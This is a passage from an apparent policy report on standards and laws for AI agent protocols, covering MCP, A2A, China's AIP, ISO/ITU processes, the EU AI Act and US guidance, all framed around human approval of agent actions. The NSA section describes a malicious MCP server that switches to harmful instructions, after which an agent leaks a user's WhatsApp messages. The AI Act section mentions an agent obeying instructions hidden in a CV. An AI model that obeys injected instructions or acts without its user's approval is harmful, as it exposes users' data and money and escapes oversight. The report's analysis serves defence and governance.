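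The IETF can also require software to support a safeguard without deciding when people must use it. RFC 3365, from 2002, requires IETF protocols to include strong security that every implementation supports, though operators may leave it off. The IETF could treat oversight similarly by requiring every conforming agent to be able to pause for approval, carry a signed answer to the next agent and obey a revocation. Each operator would decide which actions needed a person's approval.

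This would be stronger than an MCP extension, which a developer can omit. A careless travel company could still switch the feature off. But a bank, card network or legislature that wanted approvals for payments would only have to require companies to turn it on, and the hotel's agent would already be able to check the answer.

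## Formal international bodies and rivalry between states

Governments or their national standards bodies vote at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whereas the IETF does not hold votes. World Trade Organization rules give governments a reason to care about the results. Members are supposed to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist, and a regulation that follows such a standard is harder to challenge as a trade barrier. A country that gets its own rule adopted internationally can therefore defend it more easily at home, though it is debatable how far rules about goods apply to software agents.

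### Who votes

Each country has one member in ISO and one in the IEC. The American member of ISO, ANSI, is a private non-profit, while the Chinese member, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), is a government agency. Each member decides which committees to join as a participating member, or P-member, which obliges it to vote. ISO and the IEC work jointly on information technology in the committee JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 P-members at its May plenary in São Paulo, including the United States, China and Russia.

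A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote, and in a large committee at least five of them must promise to provide experts. The draft standard later needs the same two-thirds majority, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If 30 P-members vote and nobody else does, eight negative votes stop the draft. The United States or China would then need seven allies to block a text and many more to pass one.

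Committees settle most smaller matters by consensus, which doesn't require every member to agree. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended one project by nine months despite a recorded British objection.

The ITU is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. Its study groups have two main ways to approve a standard, which the ITU calls a Recommendation. Under the traditional process, a study group "determines" that a draft is ready and the ITU consults all member states. At least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide on the draft. Any member state at the meeting where it decides can then block the draft by opposing it. Under the faster alternative, the study group "consents" to a draft, which takes effect after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a serious objection.

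The ITU's security group, Study Group 17, met in Geneva in June 2026. It approved ten texts by the traditional process but failed to approve another, a guide to digital watermarking (ITU, 2026). It also chose that process, which lets a single government block a text, for several of its new projects on agents.

### Work on agents in 2026

ISO has only just begun work on agents. In August 2026 it opened a ballot on whether to start ISO/NP 26983, a governance framework for managing the trustworthiness of agents. The proposal belongs to ISO/TC 307, the committee on blockchain. ISO (2026) lists it at the voting stage (10.20) and allows 36 months for development, so even if members voted yes, the standard would probably not appear before late 2029. The highlights of JTC 1's May plenary included the metaverse, brain-inspired computing and 3D printing, but no project on agents.

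SC 42 has done more on human control of AI in general. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records a 2021 decision to ballot a standard on controllability, which became ISO/IEC TS 8200, and a 2023 decision to ballot guidance on human oversight, now numbered 42105. A third project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging. SC 42 clarified in 2024 that its scope includes requirements and guidance on an information model for recording events, which could make two firms' logs easier to compare. These documents deal mainly with how an organisation controls its own system. A travel company could follow all three without giving the hotel's agent any evidence that the traveller had approved a deposit.

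The ITU has been much busier. Study Group 17 had 25 projects on agents by the end of its June meeting, 17 of them new, according to ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). The group had approved none of them. Only one, X.sr-AI, had been "determined", the stage before approval, and it sets security requirements for AI systems in general. The group's next full meeting is in January 2027. Study Groups 11, 13 and 21 also have work on agents.

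| Document | Body | Subject | Stage in 2026 | Oversight or containment content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/NP 26983 | ISO/TC 307 | Governance of agent trustworthiness | Ballot on starting work | Trustworthiness in general |
| X.sr-AI | ITU Study Group 17 | Security of AI systems | Determined in June | General security requirements |
| X.AIA-dii-req | ITU Study Group 17 | Identity across different makers' agents | New in June | Revocation, least privilege, safe delegation, audit |
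| X.aiidm | ITU Study Group 17 | A common data model for agent identity | New in June | Links an agent to whoever controls it |
| X.S-AIAI | ITU Study Group 17 | Agents calling other agents and tools | New in June | Security requirements and a standard workflow |
| F.AAI | ITU Study Group 21 | Interoperability between agents | Draft | None in its stated purpose |

F.AAI is the closest of these to A2A. ITU's *AI Agents* describes it as using common task and message objects so that agents can find tasks and communicate. According to ITU's *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025), two Chinese research institutes proposed it in September 2025. Google had released A2A five months earlier.

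The most promising work on human oversight is at an even earlier stage. In July 2026 the ITU launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents. Its terms of reference suggest a study of how to build human oversight into trust systems, covering what should trigger an intervention, when to escalate, what audit trail to keep and who is accountable. A2A has a pause for authorisation but no rule on when to use it, so the study could supply one. But a focus group can't issue standards, and this one's terms put agent protocols and AI governance out of scope, so another body would have to turn a list of triggers into a message that agents must send.

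### Power and the choice of a common standard

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often see the benefit of a common arrangement but disagree about which one to adopt. Several arrangements may be efficient, meaning that no state can do better without another doing worse, and the states' relative power determines which one they adopt.

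In an invented example, the United States and China each choose either MCP with A2A or China's own Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP). Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China uses MCP and A2A | China uses AIP |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses MCP and A2A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| United States uses AIP | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The United States and China both prefer either shared standard to a split, and once they share one, neither gains by abandoning it unilaterally. Further technical study won't settle which standard they share, because their disagreement doesn't come from a misunderstanding. Krasner describes three ways a state can use power in this situation. It can decide who takes part, move first so that others have to follow, or change the payoffs by linking the standard to another issue. If Washington threatened to withhold chips worth 2 to China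 unless it used MCP and A2A, China's payoff from a shared AIP would fall from 3 to 1, and it would then prefer the American protocols too.

The table sets the value of a split at zero for both sides, which is doubtful for two economies this large. Let s be China's payoff from using AIP while the United States keeps MCP and A2A. China will adopt the American protocols only if s is less than 2. If its home market makes s equal to 2.5, it will keep AIP whatever the United States does. A good gateway between the two systems raises the payoff from a split for both countries, which makes a split less harmful but also more likely.

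Krasner tested the argument on international communications. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as with radio broadcasting and satellite photography, no common rules emerged and the strong states did as they liked. States created common rules where power was more even, as with radio frequencies and telecommunications, and those rules changed as the balance of power shifted. The payoffs in his account go to states, so an arrangement can be efficient for both governments without protecting a hotel guest.

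### National systems and influence abroad

Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe thought this account left out how international standards bodies work. In *Setting International Standards* (2003) and the book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), they argued that a country's influence in these bodies depends on how well its own standards system fits their structure. ISO and the IEC have one member per country. A country with a single, well-organised national body learns of proposals early, tells its firms and sends delegates who agree with one another. Several European countries have systems like this. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and ANSI has limited authority over them.

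A survey covered firms in the United States and Europe in several manufacturing industries that use ISO and IEC standards. Firms reported how early they learned of new proposals, how they took part and how often they changed the result. American firms tended to learn of proposals later and to report less success than European ones, despite the size of the American economy.

The book also looks at financial reporting, where the United States does have one dominant national standard-setter, while several continental European countries had weaker or more scattered arrangements. A second survey, of companies' senior finance staff, found that American and British firms had the advantage in this field, the reverse of the first survey's result. National power can't easily explain why the same country does well in one field and badly in another. The weakness of both surveys is that firms judged their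 own influence, and a disappointed firm may underrate it.

Krasner's theory suggests that the strongest country's agent protocols will prevail, or that a rival with a large enough market will force concessions or adopt its own protocols. Mattli and Büthe's theory suggests that the outcome depends on the forum. If the decision moves to ISO or the ITU, countries with centralised standards systems, such as China, should have more influence than their technology alone would give them, and the United States should have less.

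### China's standards for connecting agents

China announced its national standards for connecting agents on 26 June 2026. The series, GB/Z 185-2026, has seven parts, covering the general architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. The "Z" marks it as technical guidance, which companies don't have to follow. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports that a state standards institute led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others.

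China's industry ministry, MIIT, oversaw the work. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) acknowledges MCP and A2A but says that they have produced no consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. Under the Chinese design, an agent first goes through registration and verification. A registration service then gives it an account, credentials and a unique code, and can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, and access control applies throughout, including when an agent calls a tool.

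This scheme is stricter than the Western protocols on identity and revocation. MCP only recommends that clients identify themselves, and A2A makes signed agent cards optional. MIIT describes traceability as a benefit of the codes, but its explanation doesn't specify what records to keep or include a step for a person to approve an action. A fully registered Chinese booking agent could still pay a non-refundable deposit without asking its user.

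The design also changes who can stop an agent. A traveller using A2A can refuse an authorisation request if the agent makes one. In the Chinese system, a registration service can cut off the agent itself, which would help if the agent were harming strangers and its owner wouldn't act. But the service could also cut off an agent for political reasons, and the traveller gains no new way to intervene.

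SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards for European industry, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that SAC plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot organisations test it. Standards on auditing agents will follow, though it isn't clear whether they will be mandatory. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a Chinese identifier, and thinks China is highly likely to take its protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU later.

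China may add further requirements. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of a wider push to use AI across the economy. According to a translation on Coinlive, the guidelines promote AIP and support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public safety.

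China tried something similar in 2003, when it announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support WAPI, a Chinese alternative to the security method used in Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to get the encryption. The American government objected, and in 2004 China postponed the rule indefinitely. China then took WAPI to ISO and the IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006 and approved the rival American-backed method. A few years later, Chinese regulators began approving Wi-Fi phones for sale if they also supported WAPI, and manufacturers including Apple added it.

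Both theories explain part of what happened. American pressure delayed the rule, and foreign phone makers eventually added WAPI to gain access to the Chinese market. But being well organised was not enough for China's national body to win an international ballot. The phones ended up supporting two standards, and foreign agents could do the same, with a Chinese code added to software that otherwise runs on MCP and A2A.

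### How the predictions compare with the record

The American government's language fits Krasner's account. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and to American leadership in international standards bodies. The initiative supports standards that industry writes. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) commits the agency to "maintain leadership" on agents in international standards bodies.

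The chair of SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, is Wael Diab, an American who serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. ANSI runs its secretariat. In late 2024 Americans also led its working group on data, while China led one of the five main working groups. These positions don't fit well with the idea that the American system is a handicap at ISO, although a chair is supposed to be neutral and has no extra vote.

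ITU credits South Korea with about 78 of the 221 written contributions to the June meeting of its Study Group 17, China with 73, the United Kingdom with 19 and the United States with one. South Korea and China together supplied 68%. The group accepted 71 of the 78 new projects proposed to it. South Korea is a much weaker state than the United States, so its lead supports Mattli and Büthe's account better than a simple theory of power.

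The figures are a limited test because they cover all of the group's work, from quantum cryptography to connected cars, and a count of papers is a poor measure of their effect. European countries with well-organised national bodies hardly took part. France supplied 1.5 contributions and Germany isn't on the list. American companies may also stay away because they don't need the ITU, since they already control MCP and A2A and can work through the Agentic AI Foundation. One contribution may therefore reflect indifference more than weakness. Krasner would expect a strong state to ignore a forum where it might have to compromise.

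Chinese companies have done something neither theory quite predicted. IETF slides from the session in Vienna list eight presenters for the agent proposal: three from Huawei, two from Cisco, and one each from China Mobile, Alibaba and Nokia. They presented a layer meant to run underneath MCP and A2A, instead of presenting AIP.

In 2019, by contrast, Huawei, China Mobile and others took New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, to the ITU. The IETF and several Western governments opposed it, and it was not adopted. The companies' decision to bring agent work to the IETF suggests that they now see more to gain from joining the Western-led process than from bypassing it, at least on this subject.

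Huawei takes part in almost all of these efforts. It helped to write the Chinese standards, and one of its employees is vice-chair of the ITU's focus group, whose chair is from the French company Thales. Huawei and Lenovo both joined the Agentic AI Foundation as Gold members in February 2026. In its statement to the foundation, Huawei called agents "core to many of our technologies and products". Huawei sells phones and network equipment in many countries, so it has good reason to support whichever protocol each market uses, even if its government prefers one of them. Alibaba Cloud and Baidu both began supporting MCP in April 2025.

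So far there is a Chinese alternative but no real split. The most likely cause of a split would be a mandatory identity code that foreign agents couldn't obtain, or American rules that kept Chinese companies out of shared projects. The WAPI case suggests that a mandatory code that foreigners could obtain would raise costs without separating the two markets.

### How a split would affect oversight

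Suppose China does move to AIP and a Chinese traveller wants to book the hotel in Lisbon. The traveller's agent has a Chinese identity code and the hotel's agent uses A2A, so a gateway has to translate between them. The gateway can easily pass on the dates and the price, but probably not the identity, because the hotel has no way to check a Chinese credential. The gateway would then sign in to the hotel under its own name, and if the traveller later disputed the charge, the hotel's records would name the gateway.

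Revocation also takes effect more slowly across the border. If the Chinese registration service suspends the agent at noon, the hotel will keep serving it until the gateway refreshes its information. With two gateways in a row, each refreshing once an hour, that could take nearly two hours. A request for approval may not cross at all if the Chinese side has no equivalent of A2A's authorisation state, and a gateway operator competing for business will be tempted to answer on the traveller's behalf.

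A split could also encourage each side to keep its rules light so that its protocol spreads faster in other countries. Brazil or Indonesia might choose the system that is cheaper to adopt, and stricter approval rules would make a system less attractive to them. The network effect described earlier for developers would apply to countries too.

A split between rival blocs can also spread strict standards. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel observed that carmakers often built to California's strict emission limits even for buyers elsewhere, because the state was too big a market to leave and a single design was cheaper than two. If one bloc required signed approvals for payments, companies might build them into every agent they sell. A split would let that bloc act without its rival's consent, which the ITU's traditional process requires.

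But software is easier to vary by region than a car engine. A company can leave the approval code in its product everywhere and switch on the prompt only for customers in the strict bloc. The rest of the world would get the capability without the protection, at least until another country required companies to turn the prompt on.

The Chinese standards would strengthen identity and revocation within China, and foreign companies that want to sell there may adopt the codes. But the standards offer little on human approval, where MCP and A2A are also weak. A split would therefore mostly harm transactions that cross between the systems, and neither bloc has yet produced a strict approval rule that might make up for that harm.

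### Promises to keep humans in control

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails", while China said the two countries should always keep AI under human control. Catherine Thorbecke reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

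On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

These are political commitments, and as reported, none names a protocol or technical standard. Only the British plan sets out a process that might lead to one. China has come closer to addressing agent protocols. On 17 July 2026 its internet regulator proposed an international initiative on trust and interoperability between agents, with common standards among its topics, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* reports that 29 countries had agreed a day earlier to found a Chinese-proposed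 organisation for cooperation on AI. The organisation could become another forum for AIP, though nothing yet obliges its members to use the protocol.

"Human control" is also vague enough that governments can agree on it and still build different systems. The term covers both an official suspending an agent's registration and a traveller refusing a deposit. Two countries could both keep the promise and still have no shared approval message for their agents to exchange.

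## When law makes a standard binding

Unlike a government's promise to keep humans in control of AI, a law can give a hotel guest something to enforce. Legislators can write technical rules themselves or give legal force to rules that engineers have already written. They often prefer the second method because engineers know the systems better and can revise a text faster than a parliament can. How the law makes a standard binding affects how much freedom firms keep and whether the standard's recommendations remain optional.

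### Five legal routes

A direct mandate is a statute that requires firms to use a technology it names. In 2019, for example, the US Congress required phone companies to adopt a particular system for authenticating callers.

When a regulation incorporates a standard by reference, it cites the standard instead of repeating it, and the cited text becomes part of the rule. American federal agencies must buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and since January 2018 the rules for those purchases have cited version 2.0 of the W3C's accessibility guidelines. The W3C published version 2.1 that June, but the rules stayed with 2.0 because an American regulation incorporates one particular edition. A rule that cited a release of MCP would go out of date even faster.

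The European Union mainly uses a looser method, the presumption of conformity. Legislation sets a broad requirement, and authorities presume that a firm has met it if the firm follows an approved standard. The firm can take another approach, but then it has to show that the approach meets the requirement.

A procurement requirement binds only suppliers that want the government's business. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, for example, is a guideline on protecting sensitive government information. The US Defense Department wrote it into its contracts, and suppliers that handled such information had to comply by the end of 2017.

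Courts decide liability after something has gone wrong, by asking whether a firm took enough care. Following the industry's usual practice helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. A US appeals court held their owner liable even though most tug owners hadn't installed radios. A company whose agent empties an account could therefore still lose in court, even if it points out that MCP leaves human approval optional.

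| Route | Example | Can a firm use a different method? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mandate | Caller authentication in the US | No, unless the regulator grants an exemption |
| Incorporation by reference | Web accessibility in federal purchasing | Only if the regulation allows an equivalent |
| Presumption of conformity | Standards under the EU AI Act | Yes, but it has to show that it meets the law |
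| Procurement | NIST's guideline in defence contracts | Yes, if it gives up the contract |
| Liability | Radios on tugboats | Yes, at its own risk |

Some liability rules already reward a confirmation step. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which forty-nine American states have adopted, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system can usually cancel the transaction by acting promptly, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. But the rule covers a mistake by an individual, and the act also lets two electronic agents form a contract that no human has reviewed. A traveller whose own agent books thirty nights instead of three would therefore probably need another defence.

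The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make European law stricter on software. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for harms including the destruction of a private person's data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a lost hotel deposit. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes it was defective. Free software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into its own product is responsible for the result.

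None of these routes automatically strengthens a weak standard. If a regulator incorporated MCP's page on tools by reference, each MUST on it would become a legal duty, but the sentence about keeping a human in the loop would still be a recommendation because it uses SHOULD. The regulator would have to write its own requirement to ask a person and use the protocol only for the message format.

### Logs, human oversight and security in the AI Act

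The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies most of its detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others have a use listed in Annex III of the act, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Hotel booking isn't on the list, so the agents in the Lisbon example would normally escape these duties even if they spent a lot of money. The duties would apply to a recruitment firm's agent that reads applications and chooses whom to interview.

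Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and follow how it operates. Other articles require both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a rejected applicant complained, the logs should help an investigator work out what the recruitment agent did.

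Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they rely on it too readily, reject or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

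Article 14 goes further than either agent protocol because it requires a working means of intervention. But it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, for which two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A recruiter could comply while letting the agent reject most applicants unattended, as long as somebody could monitor it properly and step in.

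Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must cope with errors as far as possible, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, for example by feeding it manipulated inputs. A recruitment agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV could breach this requirement. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the higher figure is the limit.

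### How a European standard gains legal effect

The three articles require certain results but don't define a log format or how quickly a stop button must work. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to supply that detail. Its first request, in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued an updated request in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment on them. The Commission then reviews each finished text and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

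That citation makes a text a harmonised standard with legal effect. Under Article 40, a system that follows it is presumed to conform, but only for the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's request, in a copy hosted by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, sets out this rule and extends it to parts of a standard. A firm might therefore rely on a standard for its logs and use its own method for human oversight.

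Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications also creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they are harder to disregard than a harmonised standard.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they decided, as an exception, to let a draft skip the usual final vote if it wins enough support when national members first consider it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments from that first stage will then be held for the next version.

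The first result was EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management procedures. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The standard mainly helps with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". A draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national members in May. In October the other standards were still in development, so the Official Journal had not yet cited an AI Act standard devoted to logs, human oversight or security.

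The EU responded by postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. High-risk systems with a listed use now have until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Those embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

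The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, offers another route for cybersecurity. A high-risk AI product that meets those requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces a first standard on 18 November 2026. Most of the act's duties apply from 11 December 2027. They aren't limited to high-risk AI, so they could cover the access controls of an AI travel agent that a company sells as software, but they don't include a general duty to ask a person before spending money.

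### Several firms' agents under duties for one system

Suppose an employer's agent uses A2A to ask a recruitment firm's agent for a shortlist, and that agent asks a third company's agent to check references. The recruitment firm's agent is almost certainly a high-risk system under the AI Act. A2A is not an AI system because it does not infer anything, and the Act does not require its maintainers to add an approval message.

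The act also does not clearly treat the three agents as one system. If one company sold all three together under its own name, it would probably be the provider of the whole system. But if the agents find each other through a directory and work together for ten minutes, nobody has placed the combination on the market, and each firm deals only with its own part.

| Article | What one firm must do | What can be missing across three firms |
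|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | Record events in its own high-risk system | A shared identifier that links the three sets of records |
| 14, oversight | Let a person intervene in or stop that system | A way to recall work the agent has already delegated |
| 15, security | Make the system resilient, including to errors from other systems | A common test of what each agent may pass on |

The reference checker might escape these duties. The act exempts some systems with a listed use if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for somebody else's assessment, as long as they don't profile people. A firm could claim that its agent only gathers facts, even when those facts lead to a rejection. A provider that relies on this exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system.

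The act arguably reaches the links between agents anyway. The recruitment firm can't meet Article 15 if its agent trusts every message it receives, and it can't offer effective oversight if its staff can't see where a decisive fact came from. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The firm could use that agreement to demand compatible logs and a working cancellation message. The duty to sign one doesn't cover most free and open-source tools, so it would bind the reference-checking company more readily than the maintainers of A2A.

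The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of labour in SCHUFA, a data protection case decided in December 2023. A German credit agency produced scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that the agency itself made an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on its score. A court could reason the same way about an agent that supplies a shortlist. But the ruling assigns responsibility after a dispute begins and doesn't give the firms a common way to record who approved what.

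The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification may help. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that they consider complex or interconnected AI systems. But once a system is classified as high-risk, someone still has to divide the duties between firms.

The 2026 amendment also splits supervision. The Commission's AI Office generally oversees systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model inside them, while national authorities oversee most others. If OpenAI's assistant delegates to a French recruiter's agent built on another company's model, two authorities may each see only one side of the exchange. The amendment encourages authorities to cooperate, which would be much easier with a shared trace identifier.

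### American guidance on agents and MCP

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk rules. NIST's February 2026 AI Agent Standards Initiative includes research into agent identity and security and will produce "voluntary guidelines". The National Science Foundation supports the initiative by investing in the security of open-source protocol projects.

The initiative's first documents do not require companies to do anything. NIST requested information on securing agents by 9 March and comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. In its launch announcement, NIST promised listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors, and research and guidelines "in the months ahead".

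Voluntary guidance can still become binding. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, before such standards could influence procurement requirements and their supervisors' actions. NIST's guideline for defence suppliers shows how this can happen without a new statute. An agency that buys AI agents could similarly require a signed approval for every payment above a certain amount.

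Since 1996, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act has required federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. Agencies that depart from this rule must explain why. The White House budget office's Circular A-119 defines a consensus body as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus. Agencies may still use other standards, but the circular makes an IETF text an easier choice than MCP, whose two Lead Maintainers can veto any change.

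The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive systems, published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* on 20 May 2026. The guidance calls MCP a de facto standard whose spread has "outpaced the development of its security model". The agency objects that authorization is optional, that the core specification doesn't require tokens to expire, and that developers decide for themselves what to log.

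The guidance also warns that once a user has approved a server, the server can often change what it does without another prompt. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to a system that also used WhatsApp. The server gave harmless instructions at first and switched to harmful ones after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's messages without asking.

The NSA recommends that organisations sign messages and make them expire, confine each tool to the resources it needs, and log every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. None of its nine main recommendations deals with human approval, even though it describes weak approval workflows as a danger. The NSA apparently has more confidence in restricting agents than in human supervision. The guidance is based on the November 2025 version of MCP, so some of its criticisms of sessions are out of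 date.

The document is advice. A 2022 presidential memorandum lets the NSA's director issue binding directives for national security systems, but this document isn't one. Its intended readers include defence contractors, and the Defense Department could turn the recommendations into contract terms.

### Frontier-AI bills and state laws

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

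As Transformer describes them, these proposals regulate models and their developers, and none sets rules for the messages that agents exchange. The SAFE AI Act comes closest because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If Anthropic or OpenAI had to pay when an agent deleted a stranger's files, the company would have a strong reason to make its agents get approval before taking risky actions, though it might equally choose to tighten their permissions.

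The state laws also concentrate on large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes similar duties that begin in New York on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

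A mistaken hotel charge falls far below the thresholds in such laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The frameworks might describe how a developer controls its agents, and an auditor might check whether the developer follows them. But these laws usually don't cover a travel company that builds an agent on another company's model, and none of them requires MCP or A2A to carry evidence of approval.

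### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two attempts to give web users a simple privacy signal show how much difference a legal duty can make. Firefox introduced Do Not Track in 2011. When a user switched it on, the browser sent the header "DNT: 1" with each request to ask the website not to track them, but websites could ignore it.

The W3C formed a group that year to turn the signal into a standard, and its members argued for years about what "tracking" meant. In 2012 the main American advertising groups promised to respect users' choices. Microsoft then announced that Internet Explorer would send the signal by default, and the advertisers replied that a default wasn't a user's choice. Their alliance left the W3C group in 2013. The W3C group closed in January 2019, citing too little adoption.

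California passed a law on Do Not Track in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

A coalition of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. It works much like its predecessor, Do Not Track, by sending a header ("Sec-GPC: 1"), but it had legal backing in California. The state's privacy law gave people a right to stop businesses from selling their data, and regulations that took effect in August 2020 required businesses to honour such browser signals. In 2022, before any W3C working group had adopted the specification, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other violations.

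Global Privacy Control also makes a narrower request than Do Not Track did. It tells a business not to sell or share data, and the law defines both terms, whereas Do Not Track's supporters never agreed on what websites should stop doing. Precise wording and legal force probably both mattered. The signal still has legal effect only where suitable laws exist, and businesses have continued to break the rule. California has since extended its law to browser makers, which must offer such a signal from January 2027.

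Agents could send a comparable signal, such as "no deposit without the traveller's approval". A law could require hotels to respect it. Investigators could test compliance by sending bookings, much as California tested Sephora's website, but would find it harder to catch a false approval from a travel company.

### Caller authentication

STIR/SHAKEN lets phone companies use digital signatures to vouch for the caller's number shown on the recipient's screen. Fraudsters had been faking these numbers to make calls look local or official. The IETF published the main specifications for the signatures, called STIR, in 2018. Two telecoms industry groups wrote SHAKEN, which adapts STIR to phone networks.

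When a customer places a call, the phone company adds a signed record with both phone numbers, the time and one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A C means it received the call from elsewhere and can't verify its source. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can warn the recipient or help block the call.

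A signature helps little if the other company doesn't check it, so carriers had little reason to adopt the system first. In December 2019, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to require the system on internet-based phone networks. Large carriers had to comply by 30 June 2021, and many smaller ones had longer. The FCC also created a database in which phone companies describe how they combat illegal robocalls, and carriers must refuse calls sent directly by companies that aren't in it. In August 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database.

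The effect on robocalls is disappointing. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include legitimate reminders from pharmacies and schools, so they are a poor measure of fraud. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2024 that complaints about unwanted telemarketing calls had fallen by more than half since 2021. But authentication doesn't account for the whole drop, because during those years carriers were also blocking more calls, regulators were pursuing more offenders, and some fraudsters moved to text messages.

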